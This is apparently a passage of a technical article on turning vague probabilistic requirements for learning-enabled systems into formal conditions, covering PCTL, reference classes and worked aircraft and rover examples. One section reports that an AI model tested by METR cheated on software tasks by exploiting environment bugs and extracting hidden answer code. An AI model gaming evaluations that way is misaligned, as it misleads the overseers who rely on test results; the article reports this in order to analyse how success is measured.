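# Formalising Probability Requirements and Quality Requirements for Learning-Enabled Systems

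## What it means to formalise a requirement for a system that learns

A requirement states what a system must do, or how well it must do it. Formalising a requirement means replacing its wording with a mathematical condition that anyone with an exact description of the system can check. Computer scientists have had logics for this since the 1970s, but they built them for software in which programmers wrote every rule by hand. A learning-enabled system contains at least one learned component, such as a neural network, whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it out. Requirements for such systems tend to contain percentages, which can make a requirement look more exact than it is.

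Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, give "robot shall correctly identify rocks with 80% accuracy" as a typical example. Suppose a test team has 100 photographs from the robot's camera, and 20 of them show a rock. A detector that never reports a rock is right about the 80 empty photographs, so its accuracy is 80% if the team counts photographs but 0% if the team counts rocks found. A better detector might find 16 of the 20 rocks but also report rocks in 30 of the empty photographs. It would then find 80% of the rocks but be right about only 66 of the 100 photographs.

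The sentence also leaves open which rocks matter (for example, whether pebbles or half-buried boulders count), who takes the photographs and in what light, and whether "identify" means noticing a rock, outlining it or naming its type. Until someone decides, nobody can verify the requirement, because two competent teams could test the same robot and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

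### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

A distinction due to the computer scientists Zave and Jackson helps to locate the trouble. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply it to learned components, with an automated braking system as their example. The requirement R is what people want to be true in the world: the car does not hit pedestrians. The specification S is what the machine must do to bring that about: detect the pedestrian, then brake. The domain assumptions D are facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does, for instance that the pedestrian is visible. The system is adequate if

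D, S ⊨ R

which means that R holds in every situation where D is true and the machine behaves as S prescribes.

In the braking system, a programmer wrote the controller, but a neural network detects pedestrians, and nobody wrote down what a pedestrian looks like. Training images stand in for that part of S. Using them assumes that the road will look like the training images, an assumption that belongs in D but that engineers often leave unstated. In a driving simulator, Bennaceur and colleagues varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The car failed to brake properly in some scenes with children, with people crossing from left to right, and with bad weather. But the researchers treat failures in extreme fog as a sign that the engineers had not properly defined the limits of the operational domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work.

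Engineers also separate functional requirements, which describe a service (detect the crossing), from quality requirements, also called non-functional requirements, which describe how well or how acceptably the system performs (brake smoothly, be safe, be fair). The line between the two is blurry. For example, "detect people" is a functional requirement, but adding "with an accuracy of at least 0.93" makes it concern quality too. Quality requirements are more of a problem for learned components. Habibullah's *Exploring Challenges and Solutions for Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* finds that many of them are poorly understood and hard to define or measure.

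A formal semantics is a mathematical rule that determines whether the requirement holds in each model of the system. In verification, a model is a mathematical description of the system's possible behaviour, and often of its surroundings, whereas machine-learning engineers use the word for the trained network. Verification means establishing that the requirement holds, by proof, by exhaustive computer search through the model, or by testing, and it can only start once the semantics has been defined.

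### Markov chains, paths and temporal logic

The simplest useful model with probabilities is a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. A Markov chain for a rover, for example, could have four states.

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| searching | searching | 0.9 |
| searching | rock in view | 0.1 |
| rock in view | reported | 0.8 |
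| rock in view | missed | 0.2 |
| reported | searching | 1 |
| missed | searching | 1 |

The chain is memoryless, so whether the rover misses this rock does not depend on whether it missed the last one. This is a simplification, because a detector that fails on one dusty rock will probably fail on the next dusty rock too.

A path is one possible run, written as a sequence of states. One path repeats *searching, searching, rock in view, reported* for ever. Starting from *searching*, the chain produces the first four states of this path with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.072.

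Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs, expresses conditions on a single path. It adds a few operators about time to "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Four of these time operators are enough for most requirements. All four example formulas are true at the start of the repeating path.

| Operator | Example | Why it is true on this path |
|---|---|---|
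| next (X) | X searching | the second state is *searching* |
| eventually (F) | F reported | *reported* occurs, in the fourth state |
| always (G) | G not missed | no state on the path is *missed* |
| until (U) | searching U rock | *searching* holds in every state before a rock comes into view, and a rock does come |

Operators can be combined, as in G(rock → X reported), which means that whenever a rock is in view, the rover reports it in the next state. The repeating path satisfies this formula. So does a path on which no rock ever appears, because the "if" part is never true.

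The formula is either true or false on any one path, but the chain has many paths, so satisfying it has a probability. After ten rocks, the probability that the rover has reported all of them is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. On an endless run where rocks keep coming, the probability is zero. A detector that reports exactly 80% of rocks is therefore practically certain to violate the plain LTL version of "report rocks", which drops the percentage and so requires every rock to be reported. Probabilistic temporal logics such as PCTL keep the percentage by placing a bound on the probability that a path satisfies a formula.

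### What engineers actually write

The best public evidence on real requirements of this kind comes from Farrell, Mavridou and Schumann (2023), in *Exploring Requirements for Software that Learns*. They wanted to extend FRET, NASA's open-source requirements tool, and so went to see what it would have to express. They analysed 770 requirements by hand, from missions and industrial case studies that use AI, and reduced them to 13 patterns with the system details removed. (The 2024 retelling by Mavridou and colleagues counts 14.) In the patterns "sw" is the software and capital letters mark the blanks:

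- "The sw shall achieve an average PARAMETER value of X"
- "The sw shall estimate PARAMETER to within +−X with a Y% confidence"
- "The sw shall detect X% of occurrences of EVENT"

A fourth example, from outside the 770, is R-RAV, a NASA project in which a neural network keeps a rover on the centreline of a taxiway. Its developers asked for "a minimum of X% accuracy on training and Y% accuracy on testing".

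Each of these three patterns sets a number, such as an average or a detection rate, for behaviour over many cases, but none specifies which cases to include. Another pattern specifies an average over N repetitions, which fixes the number of cases but not which cases they are. Some of the original requirements may have described the test conditions, and removing the system details could also have removed that description.

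The vocabulary is also imprecise. Farrell and colleagues report that "confidence", "accuracy" and "average" recur throughout and that their meaning is not always clear. In the second pattern, Y% confidence could mean the share of estimates that fall within X of the truth, or the confidence level of a statistical interval. One pattern specifies only "a high level of confidence".

Fractions can mislead in the same way. One requirement that Farrell and colleagues took from the research literature is that a car's pedestrian detector should not miss an object in more than 1 in 5 frames of a video. A detector that finds the object in 80% of frames meets this requirement if it is a long-run rate, but if it applies to every five consecutive frames, the same detector breaks it in about 26% of five-frame runs, even generously assuming that errors in successive frames are independent. The second reading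 is surely closer to what matters for a car approaching a crossing, because a long gap in detection is more dangerous than scattered misses.

The collection's compilers acknowledge its limits. Its requirements come mostly from aerospace, with some from driving. The compilers found no requirements for fairness, transparency or explainability, although they expect the need for them to grow as learned components work closer to people.

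### Why one run no longer settles the matter

By comparison, one conventional autopilot must change from a state called TRANSITION to one called STANDBY when the pilot is in control. Mavridou uses this example in *Capturing and Analyzing Requirements with FRET*, taking it from a set of challenge problems by the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. Even this rule is ambiguous, and NASA's FRET team asks whether such a rule applies whenever its condition holds or only at the moment the condition becomes true. But once engineers choose a reading, every execution path either obeys the rule or breaks it, and a single path that breaks it shows that the software is wrong.

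One missed rock doesn't show that the detector violates the requirement, because the requirement allows for misses. The requirement is still binary, since the detector's true success rate over any given population of rocks is either at least 0.8 or below it. Engineers who have a complete probabilistic model, like the chain above, can calculate the rate and check whether it meets the requirement. With a real network and a finite set of photographs, they can only estimate the rate, and they have to attach a confidence level to their answer.

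Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, traces the change to conventional software development's assumption that source code fully determines what a system does. Data and learned parameters now determine it too, and Alenezi calls the resulting systems probabilistic. This is a little too simple, because a trained image classifier with fixed parameters usually gives the same answer to the same photograph, as the autopilot would. The probability comes in mainly because nobody can list the photographs the robot will take, or write a rule over pixels that separates rocks from shadows. Engineers therefore describe the inputs by a distribution and accept some rate of error.

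Many requirements on learned components are still absolute. The R-RAV network must output an angle between −90 and 90 degrees, and a programmer can enforce that with one line of code after the network. TaxiNet, which steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera and a neural network, has one probabilistic requirement and one absolute one. It must keep the aircraft within a set distance of the centreline 95% of the time and prevent it from veering off the side of the runway 100% of the time.

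### Why certification depends on requirements

In aviation, engineers cannot simply test a system until they like the results. Authorities accept the standard DO-178C as a means of showing that airborne software complies with regulation, and this standard requires traceability. Developers break high-level requirements down into detailed ones and must be able to trace each one to the code and to the evidence that it is met. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) explains that this mapping assures the authority that the code fulfils every requirement and that no code is there without a reason.

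Intentions get lost when engineers break a requirement down. The University of York's *The importance of intent* gives the example of a requirement that depends on whether an aircraft is "on the ground". Engineers might fit a weight switch to each main undercarriage strut and report "on the ground" when both give a signal. A damaged switch would prevent that report, so they might also accept a signal from one switch if the wheel beside it is turning fast enough. Even this condition would need further refinement. At every step, though, someone can point to the condition in the code and ask whether it still serves the original requirement's purpose.

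Nobody can do that with the parameters of a neural network, because no particular group of them corresponds to "report a rock". Requirements can still be traced as far as the component's boundary. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) proposes that developers write ordinary textual requirements for the learned component's function, operation and performance, under the existing DO-178C guidelines for high-level requirements. The requirement at that boundary then has to specify much of what detailed design requirements used to specify, so a vague one causes more harm than before.

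A formal requirement for a learned component will probably also have to include a probability. Aircraft engineers use numerical safety objectives, which are upper limits on the average probability of harmful events, but in conventional systems they have applied them only to hardware. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) anticipates that authorities will extend these objectives to learned components, and finds that current guidance does not explain how to derive a valid performance requirement from them.

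### The object, the event, the distribution and the threshold

A usable formalisation of the rock sentence has to fix four things. Someone must name the object judged: the whole robot, or only its detector, and in which version, since retraining produces a different detector. They must define the event so that a judge with the photograph and the true answer could always decide whether it occurred, for example "the detector marks a point that lies on the rock". They need a distribution, which specifies how often each kind of photograph turns up. Lastly there is the threshold, together with its direction. If f is the detector, x a photograph containing one rock and 𝒟 the distribution of such photographs, the requirement becomes

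P(f marks a point on the rock in x) ≥ 0.8, where x follows 𝒟.

The original sentence usually includes only the threshold, and the distribution is the easiest part to overlook. Suppose the detector succeeds on 90% of photographs taken at midday and 50% of those taken under a low sun. If four in five photographs are taken at midday, its success rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and it passes. If the photographs are split evenly between the two conditions, the rate is 0.70 and it fails.

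The requirements that engineers actually write leave different parts open.

| Requirement | Object judged | Event | Distribution | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate within X, with Y% confidence | the software | error of at most X | open | Y%, if "confidence" means probability |
| X% accuracy on training, Y% on testing | the network | a correct answer, undefined | two data sets, known only by their role | X% and Y% |
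| TaxiNet within its offset 95% of the time | the aircraft | distance from centreline within the limit | open: moments of taxiing, or whole journeys | 95% |

Alenezi proposes a format that nearly fills in such a table. A specification in this format consists of an evaluation data set, a list of measures and a threshold for each, and it applies to one exact configuration of code, data and trained parameters. However, it puts a data set in the distribution column, and a data set is a finite collection that somebody chose. A score of 80% on those photographs applies to the robot at work only if they resemble the ones the robot will take. That resemblance is a domain assumption in Zave and Jackson's sense, which the engineers have to state and defend separately.

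## What the probability in a requirement is a probability of

The requirement "the detector shall detect an obstacle with probability 0.99", written for the camera of a delivery robot, doesn't specify the unit to which the probability applies. The detector might have to succeed in 99 of every 100 images or with 99 of every 100 obstacles, or the robot might have to complete 99 of every 100 missions without missing an obstacle.

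### Per image, per encounter, per mission

Suppose the robot meets five obstacles an hour, a mission lasts 20 hours, and detecting one obstacle has no bearing on detecting the next.

| Unit | What must have a probability of at least 0.99 | Obstacles the robot may miss |
|---|---|---|
| image | the detector marks the obstacle in one image of it | depends on how the robot combines images |
| encounter | the robot detects one obstacle in time | 1 in 100 |
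| hour | it detects all five obstacles in an hour | about 1 in 500 |
| mission | it detects all 100 obstacles in a mission | about 1 in 10,000 |
| member of a population | it detects this particular person in time, whoever they are | 1 in 100 for each person, however unusual |

For the mission row, 100 independent successes must have a joint probability of 0.99, so each one needs a probability of 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.9999.

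The image row has no number because the robot takes several images of each obstacle. Say it takes ten, and the detector is right about each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The detector is right about all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so a robot that needs ten sightings in a row before it brakes misses almost one obstacle in ten. The detector is right about at least one with probability 1 − 10⁻²⁰, so a robot that brakes at the first sighting practically never misses an obstacle.

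Real designs lie between these extremes. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* analyses a braking aid for taxiing aircraft, in which a neural network looks for No Entry signs. The system takes 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows 4 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per flight. Because an aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, the assessment halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which gives a success probability of 0.9998. A network that finds the sign in only 90% of images is good enough, since it misses seven or more images out of 12 with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Both 0.9 and 0.9998 are requirements on the same sign detection, but the first applies to each image and the second to each sign. The paper describes 2 × 10⁻⁴ as a rate per flight and per taxi operation, although dividing by the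 number of signs should make it a rate per sign.

Another way to combine images is to keep a record of what the earlier ones showed. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle, and its software stops tracking the vehicle only after missing it in nine consecutive images. Five more misses in a row lead to a crash. A single miss is therefore harmless, and a per-image miss rate is of little use for judging the danger without knowing how misses cluster. If each image had an independent 1% chance of a miss, the probability of 14 in a row would be 10⁻²⁸. That figure is not credible, because whatever hides the vehicle in one image will probably hide it in the next.

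Engineers sometimes list requirements whose probabilities apply to different units. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian braking system, limits missed pedestrians to 7% within 50 metres. It also requires that in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector miss no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than 20% of the frames (that is, more than one frame). If errors are independent, a detector that misses 7% of the time misses at most once in only about 96% of sequences. To reach 99%, its miss rate could be no more than about 3.3%, less than half what the first requirement allows.

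The population row of the table differs from the encounter row because an average can hide poor performance for one group. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) words its criterion for "each pedestrian within the critical range", and leaves the detection rate and the length of the image sequence for engineers to fill in. Suppose one in ten of the people a robot encounters uses a wheelchair, and the robot detects wheelchair users 90% of the time and everyone else every time. It passes over all encounters, with a success rate of 0.99, but fails for wheelchair users, with a rate of 0.90.

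The probability of a failure also depends on whether it is for one machine or a whole fleet. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, calls a failure "remote" if it is not expected to happen to each airplane of a type during its life but may happen several times across all of them. A failure with a rate of one per million flight hours fits this description for a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours, because the expected number of failures is 0.05 per aircraft and five across the fleet.

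### Frequencies, averages and confidence levels

Once the unit is clear, "0.99" can still mean four different things. Suppose a team tests the detector on 1,000 images of obstacles and it finds 990 of them.

The *test-set frequency* is 0.99 for those 1,000 images, and anyone can check it by counting. The *probability* concerns all the images that the robot might take, weighted by how often each kind turns up, and could be 0.985 or 0.993. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* sets a separate requirement for each. The network's true miss probability, which cannot be measured directly, must be at most 0.124, the highest value at which the braking aid still achieves its safety objective. The miss rate measured in testing must be at most 0.1.

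A *confidence level* describes the procedure used to infer the probability from the observed frequency. From 990 successes in 1,000 independent trials, a standard calculation gives the statement "the probability is at least 0.983" at a confidence level of 95%. The 95% means that if many teams tested many detectors and applied this calculation, at least 95% of their statements would be true. The confidence level isn't the probability of detecting an obstacle, and raising it to 99% wouldn't change the detector's performance.

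An *average* combines rates or measurements, and the requirement must state what it averages over. If the detector finds every obstacle in nine warehouses and 90% of them in a tenth, its average rate across warehouses is 0.99, however many obstacles each contains. The aircraft example shows how easily an average can be read as a limit on each case. It sets the network's "tolerable miss ratio" at 0.187 per set of 12 images, calculated as the mean share of misses plus one standard deviation. A network that misses 10% of images is well below this on average. But if the limit applies to every set of 12, it allows at most two misses per set, and the same network exceeds that in about 11% of sets.

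The vocabulary makes these confusions worse. Some machine-learning texts use "accuracy" for the tolerated gap between measured and true error and "confidence" for the probability of exceeding it. The aircraft paper drops both words because they have other meanings in certification. Mavridou and colleagues describe TaxiNet's "95% of the time" as a lower confidence level and its "100% of the time" as a higher one, although both numbers specify how often the aircraft must behave properly, not how sure anyone is.

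### Chance in the world and ignorance about it

The same 0.99 can also describe either the world or somebody's knowledge of it. For example, two robots might each have a 0.99 probability of detecting a single glass door. Random sensor noise makes the first miss one door in 100. The second has no such noise, and its network detects either every glass door or none. Nobody has tested it, but the engineers are 99% sure that it detects them.

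| | Random noise | Untested network |
|---|---|---|
| Detects all of ten doors | 0.904 | 0.99 |
| Misses all of ten doors | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01 |
| Detects the next door after one miss | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1,000 robots meet one door each | about 10 misses | no misses or 1,000 |

The second robot is more likely to get through ten doors without a miss, but there is also a one in 100 chance that it will fail at all doors. An afternoon of testing it on one glass door would remove the engineers' ignorance, whereas no amount of testing would remove the first robot's noise. Statisticians call the first robot's kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second's epistemic.

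A requirement should normally bound the chance that an event occurs in the world, and the evidence that the requirement holds should account for engineers' uncertainty about that chance. If the requirement covered this uncertainty too, engineers could satisfy it by becoming more confident, without changing the robot.

But a trained network with fixed parameters has no dice inside it, so it is either always right about a given image or always wrong. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* therefore defines the probability of failure as the total probability of the images that the network gets wrong:

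P(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over all possible images x. The term 1_f(x) is 1 if the network f gives the wrong response to x and 0 otherwise, and Pr(x) is the probability of encountering x. Pr(x) is the only source of randomness in this formula. If a robot moves to a building with more glass doors, its probability of failure changes even though its network has not.

### Conditional requirements and vacuous satisfaction

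Many requirements have a condition, as in "if an obstacle is in the path, then with probability 0.99 the robot brakes". Write A for "an obstacle is in the path" and B for "the robot brakes". This requirement can mean two things.

P(not A or B) ≥ 0.99

P(B given A) ≥ 0.99

The first treats "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false, which is the usual reading in logic. The second is restricted to the cases in which A is true.

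Suppose an obstacle is in the path at one moment in 1,000, so P(A) = 0.001, and the robot's brakes are disconnected, so B never follows A. The first probability is 0.999, because 999 moments in 1,000 have no obstacle, and the second is 0. The robot therefore meets the requirement on the first reading, even though it cannot brake. This is vacuous satisfaction, in which a requirement counts as met only because its triggering condition rarely or never occurs.

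The two readings are related by

P(not A or B) = 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(B given A))

With P(A) = 0.001, the left-hand side cannot fall below 0.999, so every robot meets a threshold of 0.99. To make the first reading as strict as the second, the engineers would have to raise its threshold to 0.99999, and raise it again if obstacles became rarer.

Ordinary usage favours the second reading. Hájek (2014) reports the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's view that conditional probability is the key to how close to certain we are of any kind of "if" sentence. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025) extends NASA's FRET tool and places the probability after the condition, partly to avoid vacuous satisfaction.

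Moving the probability does not help if the condition never occurs. P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so it has no value when P(A) is zero. A rule that applies the bound in every state where A holds is automatically true if there is no such state. Edgington's view also covers sentences about what *would* happen, and the customer of a safety system probably cares about whether the robot would brake if an obstacle appeared. A team can test that by putting an obstacle in front of the robot, but the result depends on which obstacle the team chooses and where they put it.

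### Relative to which population?

Philosophers call this dependence the reference-class problem. It arises when one case belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the event has a different frequency in each (Roth and Tolbert, 2025, *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, adapting Hájek, 2007, *The reference class problem is your problem too*). The data show the frequency in a large enough class, but not the probability for the single case.

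A puzzle about a rodeo illustrates how a probability depends on the class used to calculate it. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only ten paid. Ten of the 1,000 were boy scouts, and nine of those paid. Three were Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian boy scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.99 if we class him with everyone there, 0.1 if we class him with the scouts, and 0.33 if we class him with the Canadians. (Taken literally, the counts prove that Alfred paid, since nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers unless one person is both. With a few more payers, the counts wouldn't settle whether he paid.) A team that has tested in rain and at dusk, but never in both together, faces the same difficulty with an obstacle in the rain at dusk.

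Treating the number as a degree of belief does not avoid the reference class problem. A degree of belief needs no class of similar cases, but a belief about Alfred must still rest on evidence, and the evidence supports three different answers. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, rejects a similar proposal for medicine, arguing that it misidentifies the issue and so offers no meaningful solution.

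Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem eases when somebody makes predictions about many cases at once. Suppose one engineer's model predicts a success rate of 0.99 for every image, while another's predicts 1 by day and 0.9 at night, and one image in ten is taken at night. Both models predict 0.99 overall, so the engineers cannot use the overall rate to choose between them. But they can see where the models disagree, collect more night images and count the successes. At least one model must be wrong about those images, and they can correct it. This helps with requirements on learned components, which are nearly always about many cases. The argument assumes, though, that the engineers can sample from a fixed distribution. It helps them predict well within a population, but does not determine which population the requirement is about.

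The choice of inputs over which a probability is measured can change it drastically. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a program that searches 1,000 images for stop signs, which appear in 200 of them. It returns 400 images, of which 190 contain a stop sign, so 47.5% of its results are correct. Now suppose that only ten of the 1,000 images contain a stop sign, and that the program's error rates on images with and without signs stay the same. The share of correct results falls to about 3.5%.

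This supports the radical conclusion that a requirement without a population is neither true nor false. The rock detector passed with one mix of midday and low-sun photographs and failed with another, so if the requirement doesn't specify a mix, it doesn't determine whether the detector passes.

A statement can leave something out and still be true. When someone says "It is raining", the listener understands which place is meant. Engineers may likewise take some default population as understood when a requirement doesn't name one. There are at least three candidates for that default, and some are better than others.

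The test set is the most convenient population over which to define the probability. Berry remarks that, implicitly, "whatever the test data test are the requirements of the AI". Using the test set gives the requirement a truth value, but the requirement is then about a set of images rather than the robot, and a team could satisfy it by deleting the difficult images.

The distribution can also be a mathematical default. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) defines a requirement as a condition on the input, a condition on the output, a threshold and a distribution over inputs, and uses the uniform distribution if the specification gives none. The resulting probability depends on which quantity is assumed to be uniform. For example, suppose a detector finds obstacles up to 50 metres away and none beyond, and obstacles can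 be 10 to 100 metres away. If distance is uniform, the detector succeeds with probability 40/90, or 0.44. If the obstacle's apparent size is uniform, and size is proportional to one divided by distance, it succeeds with probability 0.89.

Expected use is the best of the three, because it is closest to what a customer means. It also helps set the threshold. Berry's stop-sign program would be acceptable for gathering training images, since people can remove its mistakes afterwards. In a self-driving car, the same mistakes would cause needless stops and rear-end collisions. But expected use is a forecast, and two teams can make different forecasts for the same robot.

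So the reply works when everyone would name the same population. For a component that goes into many products, they often wouldn't. Stating the population takes only a sentence or two. Engineers who cannot agree on a mix of conditions can instead require the component to meet the threshold in each condition separately. The rock detector would then have to reach 0.8 both under a low sun and at midday, however often each occurs. This requirement is stricter, and it still needs a list of conditions.

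### What counts as success

Even with a fixed set of cases, people can disagree about what counts as the event. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) had this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

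Evaluators then have to decide whether a cheating attempt counts as completing the task. Suppose a model attempts tasks of some length 100 times. It cheats in 30 attempts, and without cheating it succeeds in 40 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the evaluators discard the cheating attempts. Only the first of these rates is below the 50% threshold.

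With Sol the choice moved the result enormously.

| Cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The interval for the standard method stops at 40 hours, so it contains neither of the other estimates. A confidence interval allows for statistical error under one definition of success, but not for a change of definition. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the description of the test should include them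 too. On these point estimates, a requirement that the model complete 24-hour tasks with probability 0.5 would fail under METR's standard rule and hold under either of the other rules.

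## Probabilistic temporal logic

Once engineers have settled the unit, the population and the event, they can write the requirement as a formula with only one meaning. For a system modelled as a Markov chain, the usual language is PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), which Hansson and Jonsson introduced in *A Logic for Reasoning about Time and Reliability* (1994). Aziz, Singhal, Balarin and colleagues presented a larger logic, PCTL*, in *It Usually Works* (1995). Mavridou and colleagues also credit PCTL* to Baier's *On Algorithmic Verification Methods for Probabilistic Systems* (1998).

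PCTL and PCTL* adapt two older logics, CTL and CTL*, whose formulas can require something to happen on every path from a state, or on at least one. The newer logics replace "every path" and "at least one path" with a bound on probability. Model checking, the exhaustive computer search through a model, at first covered only yes-or-no properties, which suited CTL and CTL*. *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers later extended it to quantities.

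### State formulas and path formulas

"The aircraft is drifting" is true or false in a state, whereas "the aircraft leaves the runway within three steps" is true or false of a path. PCTL has a separate kind of formula for each. State formulas Φ and path formulas ψ can take these forms, separated by vertical bars:

Φ ::= true | a | not Φ | Φ and Φ | P∼p[ψ]

ψ ::= X Φ | Φ U Φ | Φ U≤k Φ

Here a is a label such as "drifting", ∼ is one of <, ≤, ≥ and >, p is a number from 0 to 1, and U≤k is "until" with a deadline of k steps. "Eventually Φ", or F Φ, is short for true U Φ, and F≤k Φ means that Φ becomes true within k steps.

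The operator P turns a path formula into a state formula. Its semantics is

s ⊨ P∼p[ψ] exactly when Pr_s(ψ) ∼ p

where Pr_s(ψ) is the probability that a path starting in state s satisfies ψ. Nobody can calculate this by adding up single endless paths, because each of them usually has probability zero. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, start from finite beginnings instead. Multiplying the transition probabilities along a beginning gives the probability of all the endless paths that share it, and these values determine the probability of every set of paths that a formula can describe.

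The choice between > and ≥ in a probability bound can determine whether a state satisfies it. In one of Kwiatkowska and Parker's examples, the initial state reaches its goal with probability exactly 0.8, so it fails the bound > 0.8 but would meet ≥ 0.8.

PCTL* has the same state formulas but more path formulas:

ψ ::= Φ | not ψ | ψ and ψ | X ψ | ψ U ψ | ψ U≤k ψ

According to the computer scientist Zimmermann, PCTL requires a P in front of each temporal operator, while PCTL* lets the operators nest freely. Any LTL formula can therefore go inside the brackets of a P in PCTL*. For example, P≥0.8[G(rock → X reported)] requires that, with probability at least 0.8, the rover reports every rock in the next state throughout the run. This formula belongs to PCTL* because the X has no P of its own.

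This freedom increases computing time. The time to check a PCTL formula grows linearly with the formula's length and polynomially with the number of states. For an LTL formula, the checker must first build an automaton that tracks progress through the formula, and the time can grow exponentially with the formula's length.

### Checking a taxiing aircraft by hand

A small Markov chain can represent an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short and would be unacceptable in a real aircraft.

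| From | To centred | To drifting | To off the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| centred | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| drifting | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| off the runway | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last state, labelled "off", is absorbing, which means that the aircraft never leaves it. The requirement "the probability of leaving the runway within two steps is at most 0.001" becomes P≤0.001[F≤2 off].

From *centred*, the aircraft can reach *off* within two steps only by drifting first. This has probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the requirement holds. With three steps, the aircraft can also stay centred for one step before drifting and going off (0.95 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000475), or drift for two steps before going off (0.05 × 0.09 × 0.01 = 0.000045). The total probability is then 0.00102, so P≤0.001[F≤3 off] is false.

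Listing paths soon becomes hopeless, and a model checker uses a recursion instead. Let c_k and d_k be the probabilities of leaving within k steps from *centred* and from *drifting*. Both are zero for k = 0, and after that

c_k = 0.95 c_(k−1) + 0.05 d_(k−1)

d_k = 0.90 c_(k−1) + 0.09 d_(k−1) + 0.01

| Steps | From centred | From drifting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0109 |
| 3 | 0.00102 | 0.01143 |

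A formula is true or false in a particular state. The two-step requirement holds in *centred* but fails in *drifting*, where the probability is 0.0109. If engineers assume that taxiing begins on the centreline, they should write that down too.

### Why "eventually" needs an end

Engineers might prefer to leave out the number of steps and require that the aircraft eventually leave the runway with probability less than 0.001, or P<0.001[F off]. The same two equations apply without the step counts:

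c = 0.95c + 0.05d

d = 0.90c + 0.09d + 0.01

The top equation gives c = d. Substituting this into the other equation gives 0.01d = 0.01, so both probabilities are 1. The aircraft will almost certainly leave the runway if it taxis for ever, although this takes 1,920 steps on average.

Better steering wouldn't be enough to meet the requirement. Suppose engineers cut the probability of leaving from *drifting* to one in a billion, and the aircraft recentres in the cases they prevent. The average time before it leaves rises to about 19 billion steps, or some 600 years at one step per second, but the probability of eventually leaving is still 1. In a finite chain, whether such a probability is exactly 0 or 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

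Kwiatkowska and Parker's algorithm therefore searches the transition graph for states with probability 0 or 1 before doing any arithmetic. Without this search, an iterative solver that stops once successive values differ by less than 10⁻⁶ would stop after one round on the one-in-a-billion chain and return 0, when the correct answer is 1.

One way to fix this is to add a time bound. If each step lasts one second and taxiing takes ten minutes, the requirement becomes P<0.001[F≤600 off]. The original chain has a probability of about 0.27 of reaching "off" within 600 steps, so it fails by a wide margin, but a better aircraft could meet the requirement.

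The other repair adds an absorbing state, *parked*, to represent the end of the mission. A centred aircraft now parks with probability 0.01 and stays centred with probability 0.94. "Eventually leaves" then means "leaves before parking", and its probability from *centred* is about 0.052. Engineers could bring that down to 0.001, but only by reducing the probability of leaving from *drifting*, currently 0.01, to about 0.00018, which is a demanding target.

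Of the 334 requirements that Mavridou and colleagues expressed in FRET, 70 bound the probability that something eventually happens, with no triggering condition or time limit. Whether each one makes sense depends on whether its model has an end.

A lower bound on the probability that something "eventually" happens tends to be too easy to meet. One requirement in the paper's aircraft case study is that after auto-land mode the system eventually detects the correct runway exit with probability above 0.99. Under a literal reading, a detection counts even if the aircraft has already rolled past the exit.

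### Almost surely and on every path

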